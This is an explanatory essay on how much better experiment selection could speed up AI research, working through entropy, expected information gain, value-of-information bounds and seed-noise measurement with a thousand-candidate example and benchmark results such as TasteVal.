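# How much better experiment choice can gain: optimal design and value-of-information limits in AI research

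## The question, the basic concepts and one example

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing experiments so that a limited number of them yields as much as possible. It is useful in AI research because laboratories improve their models largely by trial. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new optimizer setting or a different mixture of training data, and tests it in a run, which is one training or evaluation experiment that uses up part of a fixed compute budget. The result is noisy because some of the measured difference comes from the random seed and other accidents. Researchers also have far more ideas than runs. The question is how much more a better experimenter, human or machine, could learn or achieve per run with the same compute.

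AI researchers give very different estimates of the speedup from choosing experiments better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, all from the interviewers' own network. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee while compute grew only at its usual pace. They then asked for the speedup in the experimental part of a project from better experiment design alone. One researcher estimated 15%, another 10 to 15%, and two others 2 to 4 times and 2 to 5 times. The fifth gave no number. One interviewee argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get at it. Another guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, so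 that a better chooser could pick the most valuable ones far more often. Five interviews within one network can't settle the question, but both arguments can be checked mathematically.

If choosing experiments well can substitute for running more of them, AI systems that choose well could speed up AI research on the chips that laboratories already own. Otherwise, even a laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its runs to finish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck if compute and model capability are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Whether they are is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two models and found strong substitutes with one and strong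 complements with the other.

### Prior, posterior and bits

Before a run, an experimenter assigns probabilities to the competing hypotheses, called the prior. The probabilities updated with the run's result are called the posterior. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The posterior from one run serves as the prior for the next, which makes the method convenient for planning a long series.

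To compare runs it helps to have a number for how uncertain someone is, and the standard one is Shannon's entropy. For a yes/no hypothesis with probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the unit is the bit. An even chance gives 1 bit, a 10% chance gives 0.47 bits and certainty gives zero. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Suppose an experimenter thinks a candidate change has a 50% chance of helping, and runs a test that returns the right verdict 80% of the time whether or not the change helps. A positive result raises the probability to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 20%. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the test removes 0.28 bits, little more than a quarter of what a perfect test would remove. Running it again with a fresh seed removes only another 0.18 bits on average, assuming the two errors are independent,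 because the second result partly repeats the first.

Now suppose the experimenter starts at 10%, which is more typical of a long-shot idea. The test comes out positive 26% of the time, and most of those positives are false. A positive result raises the probability only to 31%, and so increases the experimenter's uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.89 bits of entropy. A negative result is more common and lowers the entropy to 0.18 bits. The average over the two outcomes is 0.36 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.10 bits. The same test, with the same noise and cost, now yields less than half the information.

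That average is the expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write it for any experiment. Let $\theta$ be the thing the experimenter wants to know, $\xi$ the design of the experiment and $y$ its outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\big]$$

or in words, the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posterior. This is the same quantity as the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$, and mutual information is symmetric. One can therefore calculate it from the other side, as the unpredictability of the outcome minus the unpredictability that would remain if the truth were already known. In the 10% case that is 0.83 minus 0.72, which again comes to 0.10 bits.

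The second way of calculating is often more useful because it shows that an experimenter learns nothing from a run whose result they can predict, or whose result is unpredictable only because of noise. When the noise is the same for every experiment, the best choice is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Loredo calls this rule maximum entropy sampling in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. The calculation also gives a first hard limit. A positive-or-negative result can carry at most 1 bit, and 0.72 bits of that are lost to noise when the verdict is wrong one time in five, so no choice of hypothesis can get more than 0.28 bits from such a test. The interviewee who spoke of a ceiling was therefore right that noise imposes one, at least on a single run. How close experimenters already come to it is a separate question, but the example shows that a poor choice can fall well short.

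In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) derived the measure from Shannon's work on communication. Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes it as widely used for finding optimal designs. One weakness for present purposes is that the calculation relies on the experimenter's own model of how outcomes arise. Rainforth and colleagues concede that a rule of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

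The second is that Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, whereas a laboratory mostly wants to reach decisions. A run that pins down exactly how harmful a bad candidate is may yield many bits of information without affecting which change the laboratory adopts. For decisions, the right measure is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing the result first. The two measures often favor the same experiments, but they don't have to.

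### Two measures of gain

There are two natural ways to measure how much better one experimenter is than another. One is to give both the same budget and compare their results. The other is to set a target and compare how many runs each needs to reach it. People often switch between these measures, which can give very different numbers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from this autumn, measures both a compute multiplier and a performance multiplier on the same experiments. An AI model or a human expert directs research on eight AI development tasks, with 40 hours on a single H100 (a data-centre chip) per attempt. The same separate coding agent implements everyone's experiments. The compute multiplier is the compute the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. The performance multiplier is the model's final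 score relative to the expert's, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and a performance multiplier of 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31).

The compute multiplier of 2.30 and the score multiplier of 1.14 can describe the same advantage over the expert, and the relation between them depends on how fast scores rise with compute. A factor of 2.30 is 1.2 doublings. If each doubling of compute added about 12% of the expert's final score, a researcher with 2.30 times the compute would finish roughly 14% ahead. This reconciliation is rough because the two multipliers average over tasks and attempts differently. If a doubling added only 5%, the same 14% lead would count as a sevenfold saving in compute. If score were proportional to compute, both multipliers would be 1.14. A large compute multiplier can therefore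 reflect a skilled experimenter, a task on which extra runs barely improve the score, or both.

The choice of measure also affects trends. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of frontier models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The choice can also change which model ranks higher. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran scored slightly below Opus 5.5 on compute (2.11) but above it on performance (1.29). The intervals overlap a lot, so the difference in ranking may be due to chance.

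The runs-saved measure has two more limitations. The TasteVal budget is serial, with one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half the hardware would be enough in the same time, because running experiments in sequence allows more rounds of learning than running many at once. And if the better experimenter has better ideas, they may reach a result that the other never would with any number of runs, in which case the ratio has no finite value.

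### Four skills under one name

Researchers usually call all of this research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but their benchmark doesn't cover picking problems. Taste can be thought of as a learned sense for the value of information. An experienced researcher has a feel for which results would be worth having, without calculating it. They learn this mostly by running experiments in one field, so it transfers poorly to other fields and becomes outdated as their own field changes.

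For working out how much there is to gain, though, "taste" covers too much. At least four skills are involved, and they enter the mathematics in different places:

- Proposing candidates. Someone who is good at this brings a better pool of ideas, so the prior over benefits has a higher average or a longer upper tail.
- Choosing among them, which means deciding which candidates get runs and how many each.
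- Designing the measurement: how large a run to use, what to compare it with, how many seeds. This changes the noise, or the price of getting rid of it.
- Interpreting the result. Here the experimenter has to judge how much of a measured improvement is real before building on it or adopting it.

An experimenter can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the people who made the strongest human attempts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, which is a weakness in interpretation. It still had a compute multiplier of 1.72 against the best experts, with an interval from 0.75 to 3.70. One likely reason is that the benchmark's designers deliberately kept scoring noise low, so ignoring it did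 little harm. The same habit would do more harm in a noisier setting.

The results for proposing are different again. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by novelty, and none contained a structural component that was absent from the literature. None of the human submissions did either; 72% of them combined published components and another 20% tuned a known recipe. Invention therefore didn't separate the better experimenters from the worse on these tasks, which a single multiplier for taste would have hidden.

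### The thousand-change example

This example uses a made-up laboratory because it is easier to calculate with than a real one. The made-up laboratory has 1,000 candidate changes and a budget of 2,000 runs, and it adopts one change at the end.

- Each change has a true benefit, the improvement it would bring if adopted. The 1,000 benefits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
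- A run measures one change against a baseline whose performance is already known. The result is the true benefit plus normal noise with standard deviation 2, drawn afresh for every run.
- All runs cost the same, and the experimenter may spread them over the changes in any way.
- The experimenter knows both distributions but none of the individual benefits. What counts at the end is the true benefit of the adopted change, whatever its measured result was.

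Benefit is measured in an arbitrary unit, where 1 is the typical size of the difference a change makes. In practice, that might be a small fraction of a percent in some test score. About half of the changes do harm, around 160 have a benefit above 1, about 23 above 2, and only one or two above 3. An experimenter who adopts a change without running any experiments has an expected benefit of 0, so anything they achieve above that comes from the runs.

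If a change with a benefit of 1 and a change with no benefit get one run each, noise gives the difference between their results a standard deviation of 2.83. The true difference is only 1, so the useless change comes out ahead 36% of the time. With two runs each, which is what the budget allows if all changes share it equally, the useless change still comes out ahead 31% of the time.

This set-up includes three of the four skills. Choosing is allocating the 2,000 runs, measurement design is anything that could lower the 2, and interpretation is getting from the results to the final pick. The fourth skill, proposing, is left out because the pool of changes is given, but it can be added by altering the distribution of benefits.

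Some of the assumptions overstate the value of choosing experiments better, and others understate it. Real changes may cancel or reinforce each other, and a laboratory usually adopts many changes rather than one. A small run may also mislead about what a change does in a large model. The normal distribution makes extreme benefits very rare. If benefits follow a power law instead, as the interviewee suggested, the best of 1,000 real ideas would stand much further above the rest, and finding it would be easier and worth more. Loredo warns that in tractable problems with linear models and normal noise, optimal designs often bring only modest gains. He was writing about learning about the world, though, which is a different task from picking the best of many candidates.

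## Work out what perfect information would be worth

The made-up laboratory spends its 2,000 runs in order to make one choice, so the runs are worth only as much as they improve that choice. To put a number on this, write down the options $a$, the unknown facts $\theta$ (here the 1,000 true benefits) and the payoff $u(a,\theta)$ from each option under each state of the facts. An experimenter who has to choose straight away takes the option with the highest average payoff under the prior. Someone who knew $\theta$ could take the best option every time. The average difference between the two is the expected value of perfect information:

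$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set beside it the expected value of sample information, which is what a real set of runs is worth. The experimenter sees results $y$, updates, and takes the option that now looks best:

$$\mathrm{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

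EVSI can never exceed EVPI. Whatever option the experimenter takes after seeing $y$, its payoff under the true $\theta$ is at most the payoff of the best option under that $\theta$. Since this holds in every case, it also holds on average. The bound applies however many runs there are, however cleverly they were chosen, and whether or not early results decided the later ones, because $y$ can stand for the whole record. Raiffa and Schlaifer express the same fact as an identity. The expected loss from choosing wrongly after the runs equals EVPI minus EVSI, and this loss can't be negative.

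The cap holds for one decision with a fixed list of options. A run can be worth more than the cap if it gives someone an idea for a new candidate or teaches a lesson that carries over to next year's project. The formulas also treat a certain benefit of 1 and a gamble with an average benefit of 1 as equally good. For a decision maker who dislikes risk, the value of information has more than one possible definition, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* finds that the choice matters.

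A business example shows how little this value depends on the amount of uncertainty. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard describes perfect information as a clairvoyant who reveals a fact before the choice. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96.

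The rival's bid has twice the range of the cost, so describing it to the same precision takes only one more bit. Yet knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company can do more with it, by bidding just below the rival or staying out if the price is too low. Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so the values of separate pieces of information can't simply be added. Howard compares the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal that nobody can build but that engineers can measure every real engine against.

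### The best of a thousand

In the thousand-change example, someone with perfect information adopts the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. The chance that all 1,000 benefits lie below some level $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{1000}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single one does. The mean of the maximum under this distribution is 3.24. Adopting a change without testing it gains 0 on average, so perfect information is worth 3.24, and no use of the runs can gain more than that on average.

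With normal benefits, that number grows very slowly with the size of the pool. The share of a normal distribution lying above $x$ falls off roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so the best of $n$ draws is near the point where $n\,e^{-x^2/2}$ equals 1, which is $x = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. The exact average for the best draw is 1.54 with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100, 3.24 with 1,000, 3.85 with 10,000 and 4.86 with a million.

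A laboratory with a thousand times as many ideas, and perfect knowledge of every one, would end up with a change only 50% better. Increasing the spread in the ideas' quality from 1 to 1.5 would bring the same improvement without any extra ideas.

### What a plain design already gets

Suppose an experimenter simply gives every change two runs and adopts the one with the highest average result. Averaging two runs cuts the noise variance from 4 to 2. The true benefits have variance 1, so the reliability, meaning their share of the variance in the measured averages, is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

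By Bayes' rule, the expected true benefit is only a third of the measured one, so a change that measures 3 above the baseline has a posterior mean of 1. Before the runs, each posterior mean is a random quantity. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that, for normal benefits and noise, its variance equals the prior variance minus the posterior variance, which here is 1 minus 2/3, or 1/3. The experimenter is therefore picking the highest of 1,000 normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.577 (the square root of 1/3). The highest averages 3.24 times 0.577, or 1.87. Since a posterior mean is the average true benefit given the results, 1.87 is also the average true benefit of the change the laboratory picks.

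The winning change measures 5.6 on average, three times its true benefit, because changes reach the top of a noisy ranking partly by luck. Oil companies had the same problem when they bid for drilling rights. In a paper from Howard and Matheson's collection, Capen, Clapp and Campbell simulated the estimates of 12 serious bidders in frontier conditions like those of Alaska's North Slope, and the highest estimate of the reserves was about four times too high. If every change gets the same number of runs, the laboratory can correct for this by shrinking every result by the same factor. It should then expect an improvement smaller than 5.6, but the ranking stays the same, so it still adopts the same change.

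Perfect information is worth 3.24 and the plain design gets 1.87, so no better use of the same 2,000 runs could gain more than a factor of 1.73. The expected maximum cancels out of the ratio, which leaves the square root of 3. For any number of candidates, as long as benefits and noise are normal and every candidate gets the same number of runs, the ceiling is

$$\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{\text{value of the equal split}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

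| Runs per change | Total runs | Reliability | True benefit of the pick | Ceiling on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 2.29 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.67 | 2.65 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 0.80 | 2.90 | 1.12 |

Noise lowers what everyone achieves, but it raises the ceiling on improvement, because a laboratory with very noisy results is further from the clairvoyant. The interviewee who thought noise limits how good an experimenter can get was talking about how much of that distance anyone could cover, which the ceiling doesn't measure. A laboratory whose measurements are already reliable has little left to gain from better selection within its pool. At a reliability of 0.8, even a clairvoyant's pick would be only 12% better than the laboratory's.

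The ceiling limits the benefit from a given budget, but the proportional saving in runs can be much larger. If an experimenter reaches 80% of the value of perfect information, or 2.59, with the 2,000 runs, their pick is 1.39 times as good as the plain one. Matching it with an equal split would take about seven runs per change, or some 7,100 in total, so the experimenter's compute multiplier is about 3.6. At 100% the multiplier would be infinite, since no finite number of noisy runs gives perfect information. A ceiling of 1.73 is therefore consistent with the interviewees' guesses of 2 to 5 times speedups, although the calculation gives no reason to think anyone can get that close to the ceiling.

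The factor also depends on what the laboratory does with the results. Suppose it can adopt as many changes as it likes, and their benefits add up. With perfect information, it would adopt every helpful change, for a total benefit of about 399. With two runs per change, it would adopt every change with a positive posterior mean, for a total of about 230. The ratio is again 1.73, because the posterior means have the same distribution as the true benefits but scaled down, and the scaling leaves the adoption threshold at zero.

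Now suppose that each adopted change also carries a penalty of 1 for added complexity and engineering time. With perfect information, the laboratory would adopt the 159 or so changes with benefits above 1, for a net total of about 83. With two runs each, it finds only about 42 changes with a posterior mean above 1, for a net total of just under 10. The ceiling rises from 1.73 to 8.5 with the same candidates and the same noise. Noise does far more damage when there is a fixed bar for adoption, because shrinkage pulls the estimates for most of the worthwhile changes below the bar. I would trust 1.73 only for decisions like the one in the original example, where the laboratory takes the best of what it has.

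### From information to value

The ceiling compares one design with a clairvoyant. A second limit applies to any design and says how much information a good choice needs. Let $T$ be the change the laboratory adopts, $b_T$ its true benefit, $s$ the spread (standard deviation) of benefits around a prior mean of 0, and $I$ the mutual information in nats between the choice and the benefits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[b_T] \le s\sqrt{2I}$$

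The proof takes three steps:

- When the laboratory picks change $i$, that fact alone shifts the probabilities for the benefit of $i$. The usual measure of such a shift is relative entropy, and raising the mean of a normal distribution by $m$ takes at least $m^2/2s^2$ nats of it. The cheapest way is to slide the whole bell curve along without changing its shape.
- Turned round, this says that if picking $i$ carries $D_i$ nats, the average benefit of $i$ when picked is at most $s\sqrt{2D_i}$.
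- The average of $D_i$ over all the possible picks is the mutual information $I$. Because the square root curve bends downward, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove the inequality for any selection rule and for any quantities whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. They used it to bound how far analysts overstate a finding when they look at the data before deciding what to report, so the information in their version is about noise. The same mathematics applies when the quantities are true benefits. The information is then about those benefits, and the bound limits how much it can improve the choice.

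The laboratory bases its choice on the results of the runs, and processing those results can't add information about the benefits, so $I$ can't exceed the information the runs provide about the benefits. Any limit on that information therefore also limits what the runs can be worth. Half a nat (0.72 bits) can raise the expected benefit by at most one standard deviation. An increase of two standard deviations takes at least 2 nats and three takes at least 4.5, because the minimum information grows with the square of the increase.

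The thousand-change example provides a check on the bound. Before anyone knows the benefits, each change is equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best one takes $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, of information. The bound is then 3.7, and the exact value is 3.24. With a million candidates, the bound is 5.3 and the exact value is 4.86, and Russo and Zou note that the two converge as the number of candidates grows. A laboratory needs less information if it settles for a good change instead of the best. Picking at random from the top ten takes only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The bound falls to 3.0 and the true average to about 2.65, so using a third less information reduces the benefit by 18%.

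By comparison, the equal split's two runs per change cut the variance of each benefit from 1 to 2/3. For a normal distribution, that removes 0.20 nats of entropy, or about 203 nats over all 1,000 changes. Yet according to the bound, a pick worth 1.87 needs only 1.75 nats. Most of the 203 nats are details about mediocre changes. A better experimenter would try to learn less about those and more about the contenders, though the bound doesn't guarantee that real runs can provide only the useful information. Putting all 203 nats into the formula gives a limit of 20, which is useless because perfect information is worth only 3.24. The bound is informative only when information is scarce or when we count only the information relevant to the choice.

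### Information that changes no decision

Howard made a similar complaint about Shannon's measure in 1966. He pointed out that, by this measure, learning that you have lost all your assets in the stock market gives you no more information than learning that supper is whale steak, if the two are equally probable.

*CO-BED* (Ivanova, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) selects experiments for the information they give about the highest achievable payoff. In the paper's example, a design aimed instead at learning everything about the model wastes runs on an action already known to be worse than the alternative in the situation that matters.

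Even information about a live option can be worthless if there is too little of it. Take the long-shot idea from the previous section, which has a 10% chance of helping, and suppose that adopting it gains 1 if it helps and loses 1 if it doesn't. Without more information, the laboratory would reject it. Perfect information is worth 0.1, because one time in ten it would lead the laboratory to adopt the idea and gain 1. A positive result from the test that is right 80% of the time raises the chance that the idea helps to only 31%, so the laboratory rejects it whatever the result, and the test's 0.10 bits are worth nothing. The same is true of every test with an accuracy of up to 90%, even though a 90% accurate test provides 0.21 bits, almost half the information needed to settle whether the idea helps.

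If the 80% test is run twice with independent errors and both results are positive, the probability rises to 64% and adoption makes sense. The pair is worth 0.028, although each run alone is worth nothing. A third run adds 0.016 and a fourth 0.013. Returns first increase and then diminish, so a laboratory that judged each run separately would never start.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz generalized this point in 1984, showing that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, so any information worth having must have increasing returns somewhere. Economists dispute how widely this applies. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) points out that their argument covers only signals with finitely many possible values, and that the payoffs matter too. It also quotes a 2002 reply by Chade and Schlee,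 who thought there ought to be a rich class of problems in which returns diminish from the start. Other work on the question includes De Lara and Gilotte's 2007 sufficient condition for the effect and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024).

The thousand-change example belongs to Chade and Schlee's class. All the candidates start level, so even weak evidence is enough to change the pick, and the first run is worth 0.18. If the laboratory already has a favorite with a known benefit of 1, a single run on one of the other changes is worth only 0.002. That run still has some value because a normally distributed result can occasionally be large enough to overturn the favorite. The value of perfect information about that other change falls proportionally much less, from 0.40 to 0.08. When a laboratory has a strong favorite, it does better to test a rival thoroughly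 or not at all than to give it one noisy run.

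## Measure the noise and count the information in one run

The plain design's 1.87 and the ceiling of 1.73 both depend on how noisy a run is. The thousand-change example simply sets the noise at a standard deviation of 2, but a real laboratory has to measure it. The direct way is to repeat the same run $n$ times, changing only the random seed, and to estimate the noise variance from the results $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and their average $\bar y$:

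$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes comparing training recipes by their scores without first measuring the noise between runs. The comparisons implicitly assumed that the same recipe would give the same score twice. When the researchers varied only the seed in their fine-tuning runs, they found that the training noise was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

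A handful of seeds gives only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise is normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation with five seeds is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Twenty seeds narrow it to 0.76 to 1.46 times, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat a large run 20 times.

### Where the noise comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of noise separately on five tasks, from image classification to predicting which peptides bind to an immune protein. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds each. The experiments took about eight GPU-years. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the random initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the training examples and repeating the search for hyperparameters (settings such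 as the learning rate) each caused about as much variance as the initial weights. The total noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

Nobody trains a large language model 200 times, so recent measurements use far fewer seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned-up web corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation between seeds of just under 0.004 for each corpus. The difference is 3.3 times that standard deviation, so a single run on each corpus would rank them correctly about 99% of the time. The thousand-change example, where a gap of 1 is ranked wrongly 36% of the time, is much noisier. But papers tend to report differences that stand out, and a laboratory testing small tweaks has to detect smaller ones.

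The amount of noise also depends on what the laboratory measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the initial weights changed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was relatively stable, as was accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reported an average perplexity of 13.85 over five initializations of a 5.5-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of only 0.046.

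A benchmark score can be stable without being useful. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that HellaSwag has little noise but also separates models trained on different corpora only slightly. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. To estimate the noise with less compute, they tracked how much the score moves between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, one billion-parameter model's score varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this movement explained 82% of the variation in initialization noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. One run is therefore enough to show which benchmarks are noisy, although a high correlation across benchmarks doesn't establish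 how many points of seed noise any one of them has.

### Error bars on the test itself

Even a single trained model's score is uncertain, because a different set of equally good questions would have given a different score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 500 questions and half of them right, that is 2.2 percentage points. The formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

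Language models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. If the laboratory asks each of $n$ questions $K$ times and the sources are independent, the variance of a run's score is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{nK}$$

Asking each question more often shrinks only the last term. More questions shrink the last two, and only more training runs shrink the first.

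Researchers disagree about whether the first term belongs in a significance test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats training noise as the error bar that matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to using the spread between seeds as the standard. Models from different seeds are all tested on the same questions, so the spread between their scores leaves out the noise from which questions were chosen. Some seeds also produce models that really differ. On the question-answering benchmark nq, Wang found more significant differences between seeds than chance would produce.

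Wang is right if the aim is to find out whether two particular models differ. But a laboratory deciding whether to adopt a change wants to know whether it would help again with another seed. That is a reason to include training noise, especially if the same recipe can produce significantly different models.

### At most 0.16 bits per run

Once the laboratory knows the noise, it can work out the information in a run. As before, this is the unpredictability of the result minus the unpredictability that would remain if the benefit were already known. A normal distribution with variance $v$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$ bits. If benefits have variance $s^2$ and noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a result has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$, and knowing the benefit would leave only $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the two entropies gives

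$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. It is exact when benefits are normally distributed, and an upper limit for any other distribution with the same variance.

In the thousand-change example, the changes' true effects have variance 1 and the noise in a run has variance 4, so a run provides 0.16 bits about the change it tests. A second run on the same change adds only 0.13 bits. An experimenter who records only whether the change beat the baseline keeps about 0.10 of the first run's 0.16 bits.

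The other half of the calculation is how many bits it takes to name the best change. A certain answer takes the 6.9 nats from the previous section, or 9.97 bits. An answer that may be wrong takes less, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking what uncertainty can remain once someone has named a candidate. First there is the question of whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, there is also the question of which of the other $N-1$ candidates is the best. The information behind the answer must cover the rest:

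$$I \ge \log_2 N - H(P_e) - P_e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes/no question. Scarlett and Cevher also show that the information from a series of runs is at most the sum of what the individual runs can provide, even when earlier results decide the later runs. Dividing 9.97 by 0.16 gives a minimum of 62 runs for a certain answer. An error rate of 5% lowers the minimum to 58, and an error rate of 50% lowers it to 25.

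No real procedure can find the best of the 1,000 changes in anywhere near the lower bound of 62 runs. If each run tests one change, 62 runs leave at least 938 untested, and the best is among those about 94% of the time. The bound is loose because it counts everything a run reveals about the change it tests, and hardly any of that helps identify the best change. The first test of a change gives 0.16 bits about its benefit but only about 0.0015 bits about which change is best. At that rate, identifying the best would take about 6,500 runs.

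Later runs can improve on the equal split by focusing on the leading changes, but these are hard to tell apart. The best of 1,000 changes leads the second best by about 0.3 on average. Picking the better of two changes that far apart with 95% accuracy takes about 240 runs on each. The equal split yields 203 nats (293 bits), nearly 30 times the information needed to identify the best change, yet it picks that change only about 7% of the time.

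But the laboratory loses only 0.3 by picking the second best instead of the best. If it accepts any of the top ten, as in the previous section, the minimum falls to 42 runs.

### Ways to get more from each run

The formula shows what less noise is worth. While noise dominates, halving its variance nearly doubles the information per run, but once the noise is small, halving it again adds only about half a bit. In the thousand-change example, the effect looks like this:

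| Noise variance | Bits in the first run on a change | Minimum runs to name the best | True benefit of the pick, two runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 62 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 35 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 2.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 12 | 2.96 |

**Shared seeds and data order.** If two runs each have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and their noise has correlation $\rho$, the difference between their results has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Giving both runs the same initial weights and data order raises $\rho$. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without a first phase on artificial data, using the same three seeds for both. The models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 without the extra phase, and adding it gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The variance of these gains is about a seventh of what unrelated seeds would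 have produced, which implies a correlation of around 0.9, although three seeds are too few to estimate it precisely.

If that correlation held in the thousand-change example, the laboratory could test all the changes on one seed and then repeat them all on a second. The shared part of the noise would shift every result by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the ranking. Only a tenth of the noise variance, or 0.4, would still affect the comparison, and the plain design's pick would improve from 1.87 to 2.96 with the same 2,000 runs. That improvement is more than half of the most a clairvoyant could add, and it requires no skill at choosing what to test. I expect a lower correlation for changes that alter the data or the shape of the network, because the same seed would no longer produce the same random variation.

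Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible. Sharing a seed among all candidates within a round is compatible with this if the seed changes between rounds.

**Averaging checkpoints.** Instead of relying on the final checkpoint, a laboratory can average the scores of the last $k$. If each score has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, the average has variance

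$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

so the noise that all the checkpoints share, such as an unlucky initialization, stays however many of them the laboratory averages. Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models rank pairs of training corpora in the same order as billion-parameter models do. Averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 tasks. The gain is small, but it costs only some extra evaluations.

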